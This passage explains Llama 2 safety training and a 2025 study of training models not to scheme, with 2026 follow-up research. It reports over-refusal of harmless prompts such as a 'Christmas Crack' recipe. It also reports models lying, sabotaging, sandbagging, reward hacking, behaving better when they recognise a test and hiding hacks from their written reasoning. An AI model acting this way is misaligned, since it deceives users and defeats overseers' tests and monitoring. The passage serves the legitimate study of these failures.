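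The team combined three remedies: they added copies of the dialogues with gendered words swapped, collected new characters and conversations, and labelled each training reply by whether it contained male or female words. The labels let a user control the output, as in Fan's earlier work on summaries. A classifier rated 10.37% of the combined model's replies as offensive, down from 14.25%. When the team set the model to avoid gendered words, people found the speaker's gender harder to guess and the conversation just as engaging. This result does not show whether the model describes men and women fairly, because the setting removes references to gender. The lists of gendered words also lacked "hag" and "wench", both common in the game.

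### Training Llama 2 to give safe answers

A general-purpose chatbot can cause harm in many more ways than a translator, for example by explaining how to commit a crime or giving bad medical advice. Meta's Llama 2 models had up to 70 billion parameters and included Llama 2-Chat, which was fine-tuned for conversation. The contribution list in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) includes Fan as one of six people under "Technical and Management Leadership", without details of each person's role. Fan later gave a talk at AMLD on how the team turned the models into "safe dialogue agents".

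The team left toxic text in the original training data because removing it could have erased some groups of people from the data and made the model worse at tasks such as recognising hate speech. Safety therefore depended heavily on fine-tuning.

For the safety training, annotators first wrote prompts that might lead a model to answer unsafely, along with the safe and helpful answers it should give. After a few thousand of these examples, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators' own, so the team switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt, picks the better one and rates how much better it is. The team collected over 1.4 million such comparisons.

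A reward model learns from these choices to give any answer a score. Training reduces the following loss:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer − m)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and m is a margin that grows with the strength of the annotator's preference. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the loss with no margin is 0.31. If the preference is strong and m is 1, the loss is 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart.

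Llama 2 used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because detailed bomb-making instructions could score well on helpfulness and badly on safety. The safety score applied if the prompt was marked as risky or the score fell below 0.15. Otherwise, the helpfulness score applied. At that threshold, 89% of the answers the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. Its preferred answer matched the annotators' choice in 94% of pairs where one answer was significantly better, and in 64.5% of pairs overall.

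The team used the scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the team fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. Later versions added proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the model directly towards higher-scoring answers. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model made it harder to earn high scores with answers that people would not like.

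The last technique was context distillation. The team put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a risky prompt and recorded the model's answer. They fine-tuned the model to give that answer without the instruction. This sometimes made good answers vague, so they kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original. Deliberative alignment, by contrast, trains a model to recall its written rules and reason about them.

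### Safety scores and needless refusals

To test the result, Touvron and colleagues collected about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, 623 of them conversations with several turns. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a safety violation if most of them gave it a 1 or 2. Llama 2-Chat's share of violations was similar to or lower than that of the other models, which included ChatGPT and the open models Falcon, MPT and Vicuna. Falcon's share was close to that of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, but Falcon's answers were short and often unhelpful, and their average rating was 3.88, compared with 4.45 for the Llama model.

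Meta wrote both the prompts and the rating guidelines, and acknowledged in the paper that the standards probably favoured its own model. It also tested only in English. On a separate automatic test, fine-tuning cut the largest model's share of toxic outputs from 24.6% to 0.01%. All these tests relied on the text of answers, so they could not have revealed whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

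Safety training also made the model refuse some harmless requests. It wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that the team had chosen because they sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. A word like "bomb" could be enough to cause a refusal. The refusal rate rose on both sets as the team added safety data, although average helpfulness scores stayed about the same. Those averages could easily hide the problem, since few everyday prompts contain such words. Touvron and colleagues concluded that in some cases their safety tuning "goes too far".

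### Fan on misuse and regulation

Fan discussed how an accurate and polite translation can still serve a harmful purpose in Zeta Alpha's *No Language Left Behind (NLLB)*, an interview from around the project's release in July 2022. She also described translation as a way to give people access to education and information, recalling a speaker who said that even the smartest child in their country would have less to read and learn from.

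When the interviewer then asked whether good, freely available translation could also help with surveillance or censorship, Fan agreed. She pointed out that governments had funded early machine translation during the Cold War to find out what the Russians were saying. She said all AI researchers should acknowledge such downsides and think them through. She compared AI to a car, which her 16-year-old sister could drive irresponsibly. She thought society needed more norms about when AI may make decisions that should belong to a human, and "potentially a lot of regulation" on when AI systems can be deployed.

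Fan did not propose specific rules. In her 2023 Stanford lecture, she returned to toxicity and user safety but did not discuss regulation. The interview took place a few months before ChatGPT's release, so it is weak evidence of what she thinks about regulating today's models.

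## The 2025 study of training models not to scheme

The scheming study that Fan co-authored in 2025 dealt with models that hide what they are doing. This makes it much harder to tell whether training has worked than it was with Llama 2, whose safety training dealt with harms that a reader could see in the model's answers.

OpenAI led most of the model training, while Apollo Research led the evaluations and analysis and built the training environments. Neither organisation's public summary describes Fan's part, so this account credits the findings to the team. It draws on those two summaries, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), and on Hobbhahn's *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025), a talk from Apollo's side of the project. It therefore mostly reflects how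 the teams presented their own work.

### Scheming, covert actions and ordinary deception

A scheming model hides unintended goals behind behaviour that appears aligned. OpenAI compares it to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and then covers the tracks. A trader who does this well looks law-abiding and unusually successful to outsiders. To scheme, a model would need to have goals that differ from the intended ones, pursue them across many situations, and know enough about its own circumstances to act on that knowledge.

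The models of 2025 did not carry out long-term plans of this kind, so the team measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The test scenarios were short, perhaps five to ten steps.

Suppose a model has to repair a program and report whether it passes its tests. Reporting a pass because it misread the results is an honest error, while claiming to have run tests it never ran is ordinary deception. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, and notes that o3, one of the models in the scheming study, sometimes claimed to have finished tasks it had not. A model can learn to do this in reinforcement learning if a confident false answer fools the grader and earns a high score. A deliberate false report also counts as a covert action, so deception and covert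 action overlap. The report would be scheming only if the model hid the failed tests to serve an unintended goal that it also pursued elsewhere.

The study tested models in scenarios where concealment was useful for reaching some goal, though nobody told them to deceive. The goal came from the instructions, the context or the model's earlier training. The team found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and in models from Google, Anthropic and xAI. These actions included lying, sabotaging useful work and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

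The best evidence of intent came from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. In one test, o3 had to judge whether a record of its own earlier work showed sandbagging. In rare cases, it reasoned that nobody could check its thinking, then deliberately gave a false verdict.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

Developers can fix most faults by training a model until the unwanted output stops. With scheming, the output may stop because the model has given up scheming or because it has learned to hide it better, and a test of behaviour gives the same result in both cases.

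Apollo Research concluded that any training against scheming should still work in situations far from the training examples, when the model can tell it is being tested, and when the model already has a misaligned goal. The team designed its experiments around these requirements.

### Training on written rules

The method was deliberative alignment. The team hoped that a model trained to reason from written rules would refuse to deceive because of them, whether or not it expected anyone to check. The rules formed a specification of about a page at most. In OpenAI's abridged version, the main rules are:

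- Take no covert actions and do not deceive strategically, even indirectly.
- Treat any instruction or pressure to do so as a violation of core policy.
- Report violations, and treat doubtful cases as violations.
- If a task cannot be done within the rules, refuse it and tell a human why.
- Share reasoning and intentions openly, make no exceptions for unfamiliar situations, and accept no excuse such as a good end justifying the means.

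Hobbhahn describes the training in four steps:

1. The model attempts a task with the specification in its prompt, and the team records its reasoning and actions.
2. The team keeps only the runs in which the model took no covert action and reasoned from the specification.
3. The team fine-tunes the model on those runs with the specification removed from the prompt, so the model learns to recall the rules unaided.
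4. Reinforcement learning on similar tasks then rewards the right actions. It ignores the chain of thought, since scoring the reasoning could teach the model to write whatever pleases the scorer.

The third step resembles the context distillation used for Llama 2, except that the model also learns to reproduce the reasoning behind the answer.

The training tasks were deliberately narrow. Each had a rule that the model had to break secretly to finish the task, and the right response was to refuse and raise the problem. Since a model could have gotten full marks by refusing every task, the team added nearly identical ones in which the model could resolve the conflict honestly. By the end of training, covert actions on these tasks had fallen to roughly zero.

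### Results on unfamiliar tests

In a more informative test, the team checked whether the training carried over to other kinds of deception, using 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments in total. Different researchers had built the evaluations independently of the training tasks. They covered sabotage, sandbagging and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task), in settings ranging from software projects to company work.

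| Measure | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 32.5-fold |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29-fold |
| Deception in production-like chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 2.2-fold |

The two large ratios are imprecise because the final rates are small and rounded. A reported rate of 0.3% could be anywhere from 0.25% to 0.35%, so the reduction for o4-mini could be from about 25-fold to 35-fold.

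According to Hobbhahn, about six people spent several days reading the chains of thought behind every flagged action. They counted only cases in which the model had plainly written that it meant to deceive. He estimates that a looser count would roughly double every figure and leave the ratios about the same.

The third row of the table comes from an internal OpenAI test built from conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use, including cases in which a model might claim to have improved a user's code without doing so. The rate of deception fell by 55%, compared with about 97% for covert actions. The chat test measured deception differently and left out the complex scenarios used in the other evaluations, so the difference between these reductions doesn't reliably show how much less effective the training was in ordinary use. The chat test is still the better guide to what users would have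 encountered, and it found that about one conversation in seven remained deceptive after training.

OpenAI does not fully understand why the chat result was weaker. For GPT-5, it trained against ordinary deception more directly, by giving the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting this. In coding tasks with a hidden obstacle, GPT-5's main reasoning model was deceptive 17% of the time, compared with 47% for o3. GPT-5 is also a newer model, so the honesty training may not account for the whole difference.

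The remaining covert actions had several causes. Sometimes the model reasoned as if it had never seen the specification, and sometimes it cited a rule and then broke it. Very rarely, it invented a rule, in one case claiming that the ban on deception required it to lie. Before the training, o3 had sometimes argued that a particular lie was acceptable because it would complete the task. Hobbhahn thinks this looks like motivated reasoning, though the team did not study it in detail.

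### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, which the team also calls situational awareness, is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would do well in all 26 evaluations but might still deceive people in ordinary use. After the anti-scheming training, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. These figures exclude vaguer remarks, such as that the situation might be a simulation.

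To see whether this recognition changed o3's behaviour, the team edited its chain of thought and let it continue. In runs where o3 had written about being tested, removing those remarks raised the rate of covert actions from 13% to 24%, according to Hobbhahn. Adding such remarks to runs that lacked them lowered the rate from 24% to 18%. Recognising a test therefore made o3 less likely to act covertly, although it still often did.

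A rough calculation suggests that the increase in explicit remarks about testing can explain only part of the fall in covert actions. The share of o3's runs with such a remark rose by 2.2 percentage points, while covert actions fell by 12.6 points. Even if all those additional runs would otherwise have contained a covert action, most of the drop would remain unexplained. For o4-mini, the remarks could account for more of the drop, at most 4.6 of 8.4 points. But the calculation covers only what the models wrote down, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

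Evaluation awareness can also increase without anti-scheming training. The team compared early and late versions of a model from a separate OpenAI run that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Explicit remarks about being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. In some environments, the late version searched the files for a grading program before looking at the task. If ordinary training has this effect, later models will be harder to test whether or not anyone trains them against scheming.

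### A planted goal and further training

The team next tried the method on an o4-mini model that it had already trained to secretly sabotage a successor called "GPT-5". The team chose the name for realism, and the model never had access to the real GPT-5. This hidden goal also made o4-mini more likely to take covert actions unrelated to the successor.

The usual anti-scheming training then suppressed most of the sabotage. When the model still acted against its successor, it tended to do so openly, and in some runs it announced the sabotage in advance and emailed people about it afterwards. That is an improvement, since people can stop sabotage they know about. But when the team searched harder for failures, it found secret sabotage too.

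Another experiment tested whether the training would last. Developers often continue to train a model after its safety training, so the team gave the anti-scheming version of o4-mini further reinforcement learning, mostly in coding, with more than 100 times as much computation as the anti-scheming training. The rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still about a tenth of the original model's 8.7%. The share of runs in which the model cited the specification fell from 81.5% to 65.8%, and it treated the rules slightly more like suggestions.

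The change was larger than average in one sandbagging test, where covert actions rose from none in 600 runs to 14. The model did not mention the specification in any of the 14 runs. In many of them, it tried to work out what the test was for, wrongly concluded that the developers wanted a low score, and deliberately underperformed. The team left this analysis out of the final paper because they had not had time to check it thoroughly.

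### Limits and objections

Apollo Research considers the method insufficient for future models. The team studied the easy case, in which nothing had led the model to resist its training. A model with a hidden goal that recognised the purpose of the training could pretend to comply until the training ended. OpenAI said that it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin harmful scheming, and that the most common failures were simpler forms of deception.

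The results also depend on people reading and trusting the chain of thought, which was often difficult. Even before the anti-scheming training, o3 used words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "overshadow" in ways that nobody fully understood. One chain of thought was about as long as *Macbeth*, and in some, the model considered several possible actions without settling on a reason for the one it took.

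One outside objection was that the training might carry over between artificial situations that push a model towards deception, but not to a model with misaligned goals of its own. The planted-goal experiment partly addresses this. But a team member conceded that the experiment was an easy version of the problem, because the researchers had used the same kind of training to instil the goal and to remove it.

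Another reader asked why the team called the method anti-scheming training when it had trained only against covert actions. A researcher replied that willingness to take detectable covert actions is a very easy part of the problem, so a method that cannot eliminate even that will not simply work on the rest. He had little enthusiasm for refining this method. He expected developers to keep adding rules as they discovered failures, and scores on tests like these to approach zero while the underlying problem remained unsolved.

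A narrower criticism was that the specification requires a model to report violations, but the training rewarded it only for speaking up before it had broken a rule. One reader suggested also rewarding honest admissions afterwards, without reinforcing the violation itself. The team had not tried this, mainly for lack of time, and another reader warned that the model might still learn to misbehave from the examples.

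### Evidence since 2025

In July 2026, researchers from Apollo and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a more direct test of why a model behaves well. The paper defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. A reward-seeking model and one that acts on its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the team had to separate the two.

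The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were swapped. The researchers did not simply state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised that as a test. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish their task only by breaking the promise.

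| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed would be rewarded, which shows that reinforcement learning can produce a model that would pass an honesty test without valuing honesty. These versions of o3 came from a run without safety training, so the result does not show that the models in the 2025 study were honest for the same reason. Højmark and colleagues also report that the 2025 anti-scheming training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. They take this as preliminary evidence that such training may teach a model where honesty is rewarded without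 changing its preferences.

Evaluation awareness has also become more common. Hobbhahn said in October 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it in 54% of cases on Apollo's strictest measure. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a scenario that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). The study took a couple of days and covered a single scenario, and peralice later became less sure how to interpret it.

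Training can also make the chain of thought, the study's main evidence about motives, less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental run in which training put pressure on a model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related language in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

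The 2025 team had avoided scoring the chain of thought during reinforcement learning for this reason. But the earlier fine-tuning step did select for particular reasoning, and the strict count included only covert actions that the model had explained in writing. That count would have fallen even if the training had only taught o3 to deceive without writing about it. Hobbhahn's looser count, which relied on the models' actions alone, offers some reassurance. By his rough estimate, it was about twice the strict count both before and after training, so it fell by a similar proportion.
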